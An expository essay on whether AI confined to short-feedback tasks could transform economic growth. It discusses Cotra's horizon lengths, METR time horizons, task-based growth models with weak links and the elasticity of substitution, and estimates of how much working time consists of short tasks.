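# Would AI limited to short-horizon tasks transform the economy?

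## What short-horizon automation means and what would count as transformative

Short-horizon automation means giving AI work whose quality becomes clear within minutes or days, while people keep work that takes months or years to judge. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much this would change the economy.

Suppose a company of 500 people makes insulin pumps, and AI does every task whose result someone can judge within a day. It answers patients' calls, writes and tests the pump's software, reconciles invoices and translates the manual. People do the rest. They choose which pump to develop next, hire the head of engineering, decide whether to buy a rival, and wait three years for the results of a clinical trial. The AI's share of the work is now fast and nearly free. Does the company bring out better pumps at many times the old rate, or do the choosing, hiring and waiting still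 set its pace? If every firm and laboratory worked this way, would the world economy grow several times faster, or would it become somewhat richer and then grow at its old rate?

### Feedback horizon, task length and time horizon

Writers on this subject use "horizon" to mean different things. The *feedback horizon* of a piece of work is how long one must wait to tell whether it is good. *Task length* is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. An AI model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

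A task's feedback horizon often differs from its length. A mathematician may take years to prove a hard theorem, but a computer can check the proof in minutes once it is written in a formal language. A company can make a hiring decision in an hour's meeting, but it learns only over the next few years whether it chose well. *Short-horizon AI*, the subject here, is AI that does well only where the feedback horizon is short. Such an AI might be able to prove the theorem without being able to help with the hiring decision.

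The time horizon comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and compares their times with the models' successes and failures. METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour a model can replace at 50% success. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR rejects reading it as the length of time a model can run unattended. The model may finish the job in a fraction of the human's time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, at around 50 minutes. By early 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* cited an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a warning against taking the number literally. The horizon is shorter at higher success rates. AI Futures Project's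 *Beyond The Last Horizon* gives about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 80%.

Task length is also an unreliable guide to difficulty. Scholl (2025), in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, notes that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to get through the Northwest Passage, and doubts that Amundsen's feat was therefore three-fifths as hard. Scholl also objects that METR's tasks all come with exact specifications and automatic checks, so each has a short feedback horizon, however long it takes a person. A rising time horizon therefore shows that AI can do longer tasks of this kind, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI could choose the pump company's head of engineering.

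Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) looked at software engineering (SWE) jobs that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It tentatively put the time horizon of public models on these jobs, as of March 2026, somewhere between a month and several years, perhaps 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. The AI can work for this long because it writes tests, runs its program against them, fixes whatever fails and repeats, so an early mistake rarely ruins the project. In two very large projects, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. But it also set poor priorities and tended to think it had finished before it had tried anything hard, and these failings did more harm on work without such tests.

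A single piece of work can have several feedback horizons. Tests reveal within minutes whether a program runs, but the low code quality that Redwood Research found in the same projects would cause problems for whoever had to maintain the program a year later. The boundary between quick and slow feedback can also shift as models improve. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* points out that a task may look unverifiable as much because of the limits of today's models as because of the task itself. A better model might predict from a candidate's record who will do well, so that a check taking minutes could replace years of waiting. But it could not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for three years.

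### Cotra's 2020 report

The question grew out of an attempt to forecast when AI would transform the world. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the human brain and its evolution as yardsticks to estimate how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI (TAI). One of the largest unknowns was the *effective horizon length*, Cotra's term for how much experience a model must go through, on average, before one can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse.

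Cotra explained the idea in an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk. A language model guesses the next word and learns at once how good the guess was. A model that plays StarCraft, a strategy video game, may play for ten minutes before it learns whether it won. A student may spend an hour on a college mathematics problem before turning to the answer at the back of the book. An animal lives for years before evolution registers whether it reproduced. Each of these counts as one data point, and their cost differs enormously. In simplified form, the report's formula is

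training computation = F × H × N

where F is the computation the model uses per second of its own experience, H is the effective horizon length in seconds, and N is the number of data points it needs, which rises with the size of the model. If H doubles, so does the bill.

Cotra distinguishes long horizons from noisy feedback. If the feedback is only noisy, a developer can run thousands of attempts in parallel and average the results. But if a task takes many steps before anything counts as success, each attempt must run to the end unless the developer finds an earlier sign of progress to reward.

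The effective horizon length is the training version of the feedback horizon, but Cotra measures it in *subjective* seconds, the time the model's work would take at human speed. Computers can run models faster than that, so a model might spend a few subjective years on a novel in a few hours of real time. A long horizon in training therefore mostly requires more computation, whereas a firm waiting to see whether a product sells can't shorten the wait by running computers faster.

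In the report, Cotra thought it likely that models trained only on short-horizon problems, with methods much like those of 2020, could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of economically valuable labour. She guessed that this would hold whether labour was weighted by hours, wages or value added. Her examples were customer service, routine coding, the work of personal and research assistants, and repetitive but dexterous factory work. These jobs divide naturally into short, fairly repetitive pieces. A customer-service model could first learn English from the internet, then imitate transcripts of real calls, then improve using ratings from customers or supervisors. The ratings arrive when the call ends, and Cotra suspected that most of the learning could rely on even quicker feedback, because the right reply usually depends on what the customer has just said.

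Automating five per cent of labour would be worth a great deal of money but would fall far short of an industrial revolution. Cotra argued that for a single model to transform the economy on its own, it would have to either replace workers across a wide range of jobs or speed up research so much that some other technology soon transformed the economy. Either way, it would keep encountering situations absent from its training, so it would probably need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. The standard training method was far less efficient than that. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, trained on the equivalent of 400,000 years of play, while a professional player needs a few years.

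Cotra's proposed remedy was to train a model to be a good learner, an approach known as meta-learning. But telling which of two models learns better requires watching both learn something hard, which may take months of subjective time. Evolution, which presumably shaped the human ability to learn, worked with generations of months or years. On this reasoning, the valuable part of intelligence might need long-horizon training even if most useful tasks did not.

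Cotra was very unsure of this, so she divided her probability among three ranges of horizon length, each extending a thousand times further than the last. Computation here is measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

| Range | Upper end | Median training computation | Probability Cotra gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (from 1 second) | 1,000 seconds, about 17 minutes | about 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
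| Medium | 1 million seconds, about 1.7 weeks | about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long | 1 billion seconds, about 32 years | about 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 35% to other ways of estimating the training compute and to the chance that all the estimates were too low. The pump company's one-day cut-off falls inside her medium range, so "short-horizon AI" in the economic sense covers more than her "short".

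The report also lists ways the long horizon might be avoidable. People can reward behaviour that they expect to bring benefits later, as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth. A model might learn short steps of reasoning and chain them into long ones. Strength at short range might also be enough. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota beat human players with an effective horizon of about two minutes in a game that lasts about 20, because its excellent fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy. This suggests that short-horizon skill can sometimes be enough for longer tasks, though a Dota match has fixed rules and a result within half an hour.

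Cotra's venture capital example is harder to accept as it stands. She describes much of a venture capitalist's job as separate episodes, each lasting hours or days, in which the investor studies a company and decides whether to invest. But it usually takes years to learn whether an investment was good, so by feedback horizon the work belongs with hiring. It could count as short-horizon work only if the AI learned from a quicker proxy, such as the opinion of experienced investors, and its decisions would then be only as good as that proxy.

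Cotra ends the list by suggesting that even if some important long-horizon abilities remained out of reach, humans might make up for the model's weaknesses and get enough value from it for the result to count as transformative. The present question follows from that suggestion, and Cotra's report does not work out whether humans could do this.

The effective horizon length has not worked well as a forecasting tool. Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concluded that nobody could use it in practice to estimate training costs, because it is hard to measure and because developers can save computation in ways such as starting a model on easier material. Others have conflated it with METR's measure. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 retrospective, treats the seconds-long version of Cotra's estimate as ruled out because models can already do most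 tasks that take humans seconds. But METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon is how long each piece of training must run before it produces a score. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next word can do an hour's programming, so success at long tasks does not show that the training had a long horizon.

By 2022, Cotra had come to think that AI might only need to automate most of the work of AI research first, rather than master all of science. She expected faster AI research to soon produce the more general systems, and she thought the first step might need only short-horizon training.

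### A higher level or faster growth

Cotra calls AI transformative if it makes the world economy grow about ten times faster, which she described to Filan as doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* states the same standard as growth of about 20–30% a year in gross world product, the total output of all countries. Over 25 years, an economy that grows at 3% a year roughly doubles, while one that grows at 30% becomes about 700 times as large.

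Cotra's standard for "transformative" is much higher than the ordinary sense of the word suggests. Electricity, modern chemistry and computers all fall short of it. In *The Great Inflection*, an Asterisk debate on AI and growth, the sceptical side observes that each of them remade material life while growth in the United States stayed at around 2% a year.

Those technologies also show why one has to separate the *level* of output from its *growth rate*. Write output after t years as

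Y = A × (1 + g)ᵗ

A level effect is a one-time increase in A, while a growth effect raises g and keeps adding to output for as long as g stays higher. Suppose AI makes office workers and other cognitive workers 30% more productive, and they earn 60% of all wages. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of an 18% rise in output. If the change takes ten years, annual growth is about 1.7 percentage points higher during that decade and then returns to its old rate, leaving the economy 18% above its old path. Suppose instead that growth rises from 3% to 4% and stays there. The gain is smaller over the first decade, but it overtakes the 18% gain after about 17 years, and the gap keeps widening.

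An AI call centre at the pump company is a level effect because the firm's costs fall once and it then saves the same amount each year. If AI makes each new generation of pumps take less time to develop than the last, and the same happens at other firms and laboratories, that is a growth effect. Research gets so much attention in the debate because it is the part of the economy whose output makes later output easier to produce.

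A large enough level effect can look like a growth effect for some time. If AI multiplied world output by ten over ten years and then added nothing more, growth would run at almost 30% a year for the decade and then fall back to 3%. Anyone looking at the statistics in year five would say that growth had crossed Cotra's threshold, and by the end of the decade the economy would be unrecognisable. We therefore need to ask both how far short-horizon AI could raise output and whether growth would still be fast once firms were using it everywhere they could.

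One view is that short-horizon AI would be enough to transform the economy. There is plenty of work it can do, and once that work costs almost nothing, firms will find uses for far more of it. A few people can make the judgments that take longer, or replace them with many quick trials. AI research may also consist largely of quick experiments, in which case short-horizon AI could help build systems that overcome its limits.

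The opposing answer is based on the work that AI can't yet do. A pump company that writes software a thousand times faster still has to run the trial and pick the right product, and extra software does little to make up for a bad choice or a missing result. On this view, output rises to a higher level and then grows at the pace of the slow work. People who hold this view can accept every measurement of what AI now does in a day. The two sides disagree about how much the remaining work is worth, how far firms can reorganise to need less of it, and whether AI will learn to do it before it holds back growth.

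## How unautomated tasks limit growth

When AI takes over a fixed share of the work, the work that people keep sets a ceiling on the gain. The simplest form of the argument comes from computing. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can divide among themselves. If a fraction α of a job becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

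1 / ((1 − α) + α/s)

As s grows without limit, the factor approaches 1/(1 − α). Engineers call this Amdahl's law.

Suppose AI can do half the work of developing a new insulin pump. If it does that half ten times faster than people, the whole project goes 1.8 times faster. If it is a thousand times faster, the project goes 2.0 times faster. If AI can do 90% of the work, the same two AI speeds make the project 5.3 and 9.9 times faster. Once AI is already fast, making it faster still helps little, but each additional task it learns to do raises the maximum possible speedup.

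### The task model and its ceiling

Amdahl's law assumes that every pump needs a fixed number of hours of software and of management, and that extra software can't make up for missing management. Real firms can partly substitute one input for another. If software were nearly free, the pump company could simulate each design far more thoroughly and build fewer prototypes.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, allow for this leeway in a model of the whole economy. Output Y combines the quantities X of a large number of tasks:

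Y = A × (average of X^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A is the general level of technology, and σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, the task with the smallest X sets total output, however large the others are. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes a harmonic mean, which is 1 divided by the average of 1/X across all tasks. A task with a tiny X then greatly reduces the total, while an enormous X can only bring that task's 1/X close to zero, so the other tasks still limit the total. Whenever σ is below 1, every task is necessary in this way, and the scarce ones are called *weak links*. At σ = 1 or above, unlimited output of some tasks is enough to make total output unlimited.

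The ceiling follows in four steps.

1. Machines do a share α of the tasks and people do the rest. If machine work K and labour L spread evenly, each automated task gets K/α and each human task gets L/(1 − α).
2. Putting these into the formula gives Y = A × [α^(1−ρ) × K^ρ + (1 − α)^(1−ρ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ).
3. Now let K grow without limit. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so K^ρ shrinks to zero. What remains is Y = A × L × (1 − α)^((1−ρ)/ρ), and the exponent simplifies to −1/(1 − σ).
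4. Before automation, people did every task and output was A × L. Automation can therefore multiply output by at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

With σ = 0 this becomes 1/(1 − α), which is Amdahl's law.

For example, if σ = 0.5, α = 0.5 and the economy starts with one unit of every task, output is initially 1. When machines supply half the tasks without limit, those tasks no longer add to the average of 1/X, which falls from 1 to 0.5, so output doubles. The people who did those tasks then move to the other half, where X rises from 1 to 2, and output doubles again, to 4. In general, this move multiplies output by 1/(1 − α). The rest of the gain comes from plentiful machine work partly making up for scarce human work.

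The table gives the most that unlimited machine work can multiply output by, with and without the move.

| σ | α = 0.5, freed workers idle | α = 0.5, freed workers move | α = 0.9, freed workers idle | α = 0.9, freed workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 37 | 366 |

Small differences in σ matter a lot once α is high. For output to grow tenfold, machines must take over 90% of the work if σ is 0, about 80% if it is 0.3, 68% if it is 0.5 and 59% if it is 0.61.

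The larger figures depend on freed workers doing the remaining work as well as the people already doing it. Someone who used to answer patients' calls may make a poor head of engineering. Extra workers also don't shorten waiting time. The pump company could use its freed staff to run several clinical trials at once, but each would still take three years. The model counts working time but not waiting time, so it probably overstates the gains from short-horizon AI in work with a long feedback horizon.

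The ceiling also assumes unlimited machine work, and even getting halfway to it can take a lot. With σ at 0.5 and α at 0.5, output gets halfway to the ceiling of 4 when machines do as much work as the whole human workforce could. With α at 0.9, getting halfway to the ceiling of 100 takes 81 times as much machine work as the workforce could do.

### Why growth slows again

Once machine work is plentiful, output is roughly a constant times A × L, where A is technology and L is the number of workers. Automating a larger share of tasks, α, raises the constant and therefore the level of output. But if α then stays fixed, output grows only as fast as A × L.

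The rise could still be very fast. The tenfold increase over ten years described earlier is about 26% a year from automation alone. Over 20 years the same increase is 12% a year, and over 30 years about 8%. A fourfold increase would give only 15% a year, even over as little as ten years.

An economy can keep growing through automation only if it keeps automating more tasks. If σ is 0.5 and machine work is already abundant, machines would have to take over about an eighth of the remaining human tasks every year for automation alone to raise output by 30% a year. Short-horizon AI could do this for a time, but eventually it would run out of tasks whose results come quickly, and α would stop rising.

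Prices and incomes would also change. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that when productivity grows quickly in some industries and slowly in others, the slow ones take up a growing share of spending, an effect now called *Baumol's cost disease*. Farming, for example, has become vastly more productive, and its share of GDP has fallen towards zero. Aghion and colleagues' model produces the same pattern. With σ at 0.5 and α at 0.9, machines account for half of all income when they supply 81 times as much work as the human workforce could. If their work then increases another tenfold, output rises only from 50 to about 91 times its original level. Machines still do 90% of the tasks, but their share of income falls to 9%, and the other 91% goes to the people doing the remaining tasks.

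Aghion and colleagues apply the same reasoning to research. If machines take over a fixed share of research tasks, researchers concentrate on the rest and ideas arrive faster for a while. But if constant research effort yields slower and slower progress, as in most modern growth models, long-run growth returns to its previous rate. It rises permanently only if constant effort can sustain a constant rate of technological growth.

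### What unlimited software would add

The weak-link argument has produced one especially striking number. The United States would be "just 2% richer with infinite software", according to Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, slides for a talk by Charles Jones, the growth economist who also helped build the task model. The calculation behind this comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* If some set of tasks accounts for a share s of GDP and machines come to do those tasks without limit, output rises by a factor of

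(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP. At σ = 0.5 the formula gives a gain of 2%, and at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, it gives less than 1%.

The result depends heavily on σ. At 0.75 the gain is 6%, at 0.9 it is 20%, and at 1 it is infinite. The formula also assumes that the people and equipment now used to make software would sit idle. If they moved to other work in proportion, the gain at σ = 0.5 would be about 4%, which is still small.

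The calculation also assumes that software will keep doing only the tasks it does today, which is less obvious but probably matters more. If cheap programming let a hospital automate its scheduling or an insurer automate its claims, software would take over work that people do now. In the model, this is a rise in the automated share, which the 2% leaves out. The 2% is a good reason to doubt that better versions of today's programs would transform the economy, but it does not measure what AI programmers could do by writing programs for everything else.

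Jones and Tonetti also try a much larger case, in which machines can do unlimited amounts of the work that makes up half of all labour and is worth a third of GDP. Output rises by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3 and by half at 0.5. If the freed workers moved into the remaining jobs, with the stock of ordinary capital unchanged, the gains would be much larger, at about 48% and 100%. Doubling output would be one of the largest economic events in history, but if it took 20 years, it would add only about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth.

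### Jones and Tonetti's history and forecasts

These calculations assume that the set of automated tasks stays fixed. Jones and Tonetti asked how much automating more tasks has contributed to past growth. In their version of the model, machines and people each have their own productivity on each task, which can change over time. A firm automates a task once a machine becomes cheaper than a person. At that point the two cost the same, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because machines keep improving faster than people.

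To measure the automated share, they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one. For US private business, the share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023, with roughly 1.7% of the remaining human tasks passing to machines each year. Jones and Tonetti combined this with official data on total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that extra workers and capital do not explain. TFP grew by 1.2% a year, and they divide this as

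TFP growth = baseline + machines' share of income × machines' lead over people

or approximately 1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%. On average, machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people got better at theirs. The baseline, which covers human improvement and everything else, contributed almost nothing.

In the test most relevant to short-horizon AI, the set of automated tasks stays as it was in 1950, but the machines doing those tasks improve as fast as they really did. At least 87% of total factor productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 disappears. Machines that became far better at the same tasks would have done little for the economy, because people would still have done everything else at close to 1950 productivity. An AI that kept improving at short tasks but never learned long ones would resemble this case.

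The 87% figure is uncertain because it depends on σ and on ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate. If σ is 0.1, the loss is 57%. If σ is 0.5, the loss is 134%, which would mean productivity fell for 70 years. If the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' lead shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the explanation mostly fails. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti described the use of ChatGPT as the key weak link in their results.

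In the model's projections, automation leads to more automation. Research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. The projections set σ at 0.3 and assume that people become 0.5% better at their tasks each year. One projection matches the pace of US private business since 1950. The other matches the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

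| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Each speed has three possible paths: machines eventually do everything, people keep a share of tasks that shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or people keep 3% of tasks permanently. In the last case, which is closest to an AI that never gets past short tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve, however good the machines become. At the slower speed, the three paths are nearly identical for 75 years, because the economy has many other tasks to automate before it reaches the permanent limit. With short-horizon AI, the human-only share would presumably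 be much larger than 3%, so the limit would hold back growth sooner.

The forecasts have changed between versions. The January draft had income 19% above trend in 2060, which the March paper lowered to 13%. In the faster scenario, growth in 2040 rose from nearly 10% in the March paper to 13% in Jones's May slides. In every version, a growth explosion requires more or less complete automation. Jones writes in the essay that shares the slides' title that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

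### Bottleneck and accessory work

Many jobs could stay with humans without limiting growth. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) divides work into two kinds, "bottleneck" and "supplementary". Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its value rises without limit. The economy can grow indefinitely without more supplementary work (called "accessory" in the July 2025 draft), and the price of that work stays within bounds.

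Restrepo suggests that bottleneck work might include energy production, scientific research, logistics, national security and decision-making. Accessory work might include literature, hospitality, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics. Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computation, and that computation grows without limit. Under these assumptions, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, output grows in step with computation, and labour's share of income falls to zero. People may keep doing accessory work because the computers have more valuable uses.

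Short-horizon AI does not meet Restrepo's first assumption, and the two lists suggest that the tasks it can't do include bottlenecks. Customer support, one of Cotra's first candidates for short-horizon automation, counts here as accessory. Science and decision-making, where results often take years, count as bottlenecks. If the lists are right, AI could do a very large number of hours of human work without automating several of the tasks that growth depends on.

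Some of Restrepo's bottlenecks, however, are not weak links in Jones and Tonetti's sense, because Restrepo counts a task as a bottleneck if its value rises without limit, even if output can keep growing without more of it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara 2025) gives an example in which machines can do cognitive work but never certain physical work. It sets the elasticity of substitution between the two at 1 and gives them equal weight, so the physical work slows growth but does not cap output. If computation grows by 20% a year and nothing else changes, output grows by 10% a year indefinitely, even though people still do all the physical work and collect half of all income. The same equation could describe an economy in which machines cannot do long-horizon work.

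Complete automation removes the limit. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and find this result robust. Today, adding machines soon brings diminishing returns because there are only so many people to work with them. If machines could do all the work of production, including building more machines, the growth rate would depend on how many copies each machine could make in a year. Long-run growth could still rise more than tenfold if land and other natural resources were in fixed supply and received 5% of income. The effects of automating research alone are less certain.

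Trammell and Korinek also describe partial automation, in which machines can make more machines without people, but consumer goods still need human labor. The number of machines then grows rapidly. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and people in consumer industries is 1, consumption grows quickly too, but if it is below 1, slow growth in people's productivity still holds consumption back. Short-horizon AI might not achieve even this, because making machines includes deciding where to build a chip factory and waiting several years to see whether it is profitable.

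### The dispute over σ

If σ were 1 or more, there would be no ceiling, so much of the argument depends on evidence that σ is low. That evidence is mostly indirect and comes from the many estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.3 from a review, and estimates of 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7 from two other papers. They treat all of these as upper limits on σ. When wages rise, firms use more machines on the tasks that machines already do and also start using machines for new tasks. The usual estimates include both responses, while σ covers only the first.

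The narrower measure is the right one for short-horizon AI, which by assumption cannot take over the remaining tasks. On this reasoning, the 0.61 row of the table above is near the optimistic end. Computers' share of income has fallen since 2000 while computing power has soared, which Jones and Tonetti take as some support for a low value.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, uses a higher value, 0.5, which traces back to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations. It notes that published estimates lie on both sides of 1. Charles Jones co-wrote both papers, so the difference between 0.3 and 0.5 reflects uncertainty more than disagreement between rival schools. At α = 0.9, raising the value from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the ceiling from 27 to 100.

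One criticism is that the list of tasks is not fixed, because a firm can redesign a product so that a slow step becomes unnecessary. Under the formula, if σ is 0.5 and the pump company finds a way to do without half of its human-only work, its ceiling quadruples. Such changes would hardly show up in Jones and Tonetti's data, because their instructions to ChatGPT asked for tasks that were essential in 1950 and still existed today, which excluded any task that firms had learned to drop. Their model allows new ways of doing an old task, such as using a tractor in place of an ox, but it does not allow the task itself to be removed.

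*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model of how firms might reorganise work around AI. In the model, firms bundle steps into jobs, and AI can do several neighbouring steps as a chain. A firm may benefit from giving the AI a step that a person does better, because this keeps the chain unbroken, and a modest improvement in AI can produce a large jump in productivity. This weakens the case for extrapolating smoothly from small changes. But reorganisation cannot remove steps that a company needs. The insulin pump still needs evidence that it is safe, and that requires following patients over time, however the jobs are arranged.

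Historical estimates of σ may also be a poor guide. They come from modest shifts in wages and machine prices, while the ceiling applies when machine work is almost free. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the elasticity between labour and AI as an outcome that changes with costs and firm size. Training an AI for a task is a fixed cost, so large firms adopt first. The paper projects that by 2035, 23% of firms, with 60% of US employment, will have automated computer-vision tasks. If substitution depends on scale and price, a single historical estimate could be too high or too low.

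*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, raises several objections to their model. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks by a common rule, whereas companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. It leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow far faster than the human population. It also assigns each task to either a person or a machine, although the two often work together.

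The point about working together is the strongest here. If AI helped managers make the remaining decisions twice as fast and equally well, the ceiling would double, with no change in σ or α. Digital workers help less, because extra workers who can do only short tasks add to what is already plentiful. Directing research at the bottlenecks could help a great deal, but long-horizon tasks are difficult targets. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model machines that learn each task from the data generated by doing it. When tasks are strong complements, machines eventually do nearly everything, but the human share shrinks more and more slowly. Firms also neglect data-poor tasks because they ignore the value of their data to everyone else. Long-horizon tasks are likely to be data-poor, since each decision takes years to produce a result. When capital can also accumulate, the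 same model ends in explosive growth.

The last criticism is that automation may be faster than Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario assumes. That scenario extends the rate of the past 70 years, which AI may already be exceeding. Korinek and colleagues keep weak links in their model but assume much faster automation. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15% a year, even with σ at 0.5 and no direct automation of physical work. GDP in 2030 is then 32% higher than it would have been without AI. Faster research contributes little to this gain, partly because physical tasks slow research and partly because the model omits some of the ways AI could speed up further automation.

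Korinek and colleagues attach no probability to the scenario, and 15% is below Cotra's standard of 20–30%. But the scenario shows that a low σ does not by itself rule out several years of extraordinary growth. Weak links limit how much a given amount of automation can raise output, and how fast output rises depends on how quickly firms adopt the AI. This kind of boom from short-horizon AI would fade as the AI ran out of new tasks to take over, and how long that would take depends on the size of α.

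## How much work consists of short tasks

The ceiling on output depends on the automated share α, which nobody measures directly. METR measures a model's time horizon, meaning how long a task it can complete. If we also knew how working time divides among tasks of different lengths, we could calculate α from the time horizon.

Suppose a programmer at the insulin-pump company spends a 40-hour week on eight half-hour fixes and one 36-hour redesign. An AI with a one-hour horizon could do the eight fixes, which are 89% of the tasks but only 10% of the hours. So α depends heavily on whether it is measured in tasks or hours, and on how much time goes to the longest tasks.

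### From time horizon to automated share

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) works out the conversion for AI research using a four-step method that could apply to any kind of work.

1. Rank the tasks by length.
2. Assume that a model with time horizon h can do every task up to that length and none beyond it.
3. Weight tasks by the hours they take up, so that α is the fraction of all working hours spent on tasks no longer than h.
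4. Assume that above some length h₀ the hours follow a *Pareto tail*, which means that the share of hours in tasks longer than h shrinks by the same proportion every time h doubles.

The human-only share is then

1 − α = B × (h/h₀)^(−k)

where B is the share of hours in tasks longer than h₀, and k describes how quickly long tasks thin out. A high k means that few hours go to very long tasks, so a growing horizon soon covers nearly everything.

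Tadepalli estimates k from 96 METR test tasks that METR had timed people doing. With h₀ set at four hours, k is 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon then multiplies the human-only share by 2^(−1.31), or about 0.4, which removes about 60% of the remaining human work.

Tadepalli needs only this rate of decline. In the same sample, 74% of hours are spent on tasks longer than four hours. The table uses that share as its starting level and applies Tadepalli's central estimate of k and both ends of the range.

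| k | Human-only work removed per doubling | Human-only share at h = 8 hours | At 16 hours | At 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 30% | 52% | 36% | 22% |
| 1.31 | 60% | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| 1.87 | 73% | 20% | 6% | 1% |

The low value of k comes from the same 96 tasks, with the tail starting at one hour instead of four. That change alone raises the human-only share at 40 hours from 4% to 22%. With σ at 0.5, the ceiling on research output would be about 20 times today's level if the share is 22%, and more than 700 times if it is 4%.

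The horizon is also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. With k at 1.31, the human-only share could be anywhere from 51% down to 2%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Taken literally, the middle row would mean that AI can already do 96% of the hours of work in AI research.

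The 96 tasks are a poor guide to how researchers spend their time. METR built them to test models, so the share of hours in long tasks reflects how many long tasks METR chose to build. The tasks also need little outside context. METR rates them on 16 features that make real work messy, such as a changing environment. The average task has 3.2 of these features, and none has more than 8. None of the tasks resembles choosing a research programme or managing a team for a year.

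Only 15 of the 96 tasks in the sample take more than four hours, and these 15 determine k. The longest took 18.5 hours. METR's full suite has 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, but people have successfully completed only five of them under timed conditions, and Tadepalli leaves out the rest. Omitting the longest tasks makes the tail look thinner than it is, so k is probably too high and the formula probably overestimates automation.

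Anthropic has better data. It has sorted its own model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far AI has automated each one, but Tadepalli notes that it has published only the totals.

### Tasks across the economy

Two other sets of task lengths serve as checks on Tadepalli's estimate. One comes from a METR study of 16 experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. The other comes from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of work tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals reported how long each GDPval task takes them.

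| | Number of tasks | Median length | Three quarters are no longer than | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's timed tasks | 96 | 0.4 hours | 1.3 hours | 18.5 hours |
| Open-source programming | 246 | 1.2 hours | 2.2 hours | 10 hours |
| GDPval | 1,320 | 4 hours | 8 hours | 605 hours |

The programming tasks are real work, but METR asked for jobs of two hours or less, which explains why these tasks give the highest k, 1.87. GDPval's k of 1.34 counts tasks instead of hours, because OpenAI published only summary figures, so it is weaker support for Tadepalli's central estimate than it appears. In an exact Pareto distribution, weighting by hours lowers k by 1. If GDPval's tasks followed that distribution, their k weighted by hours would be about 0.34, and each doubling of the horizon would remove only 21% of the remaining human work.

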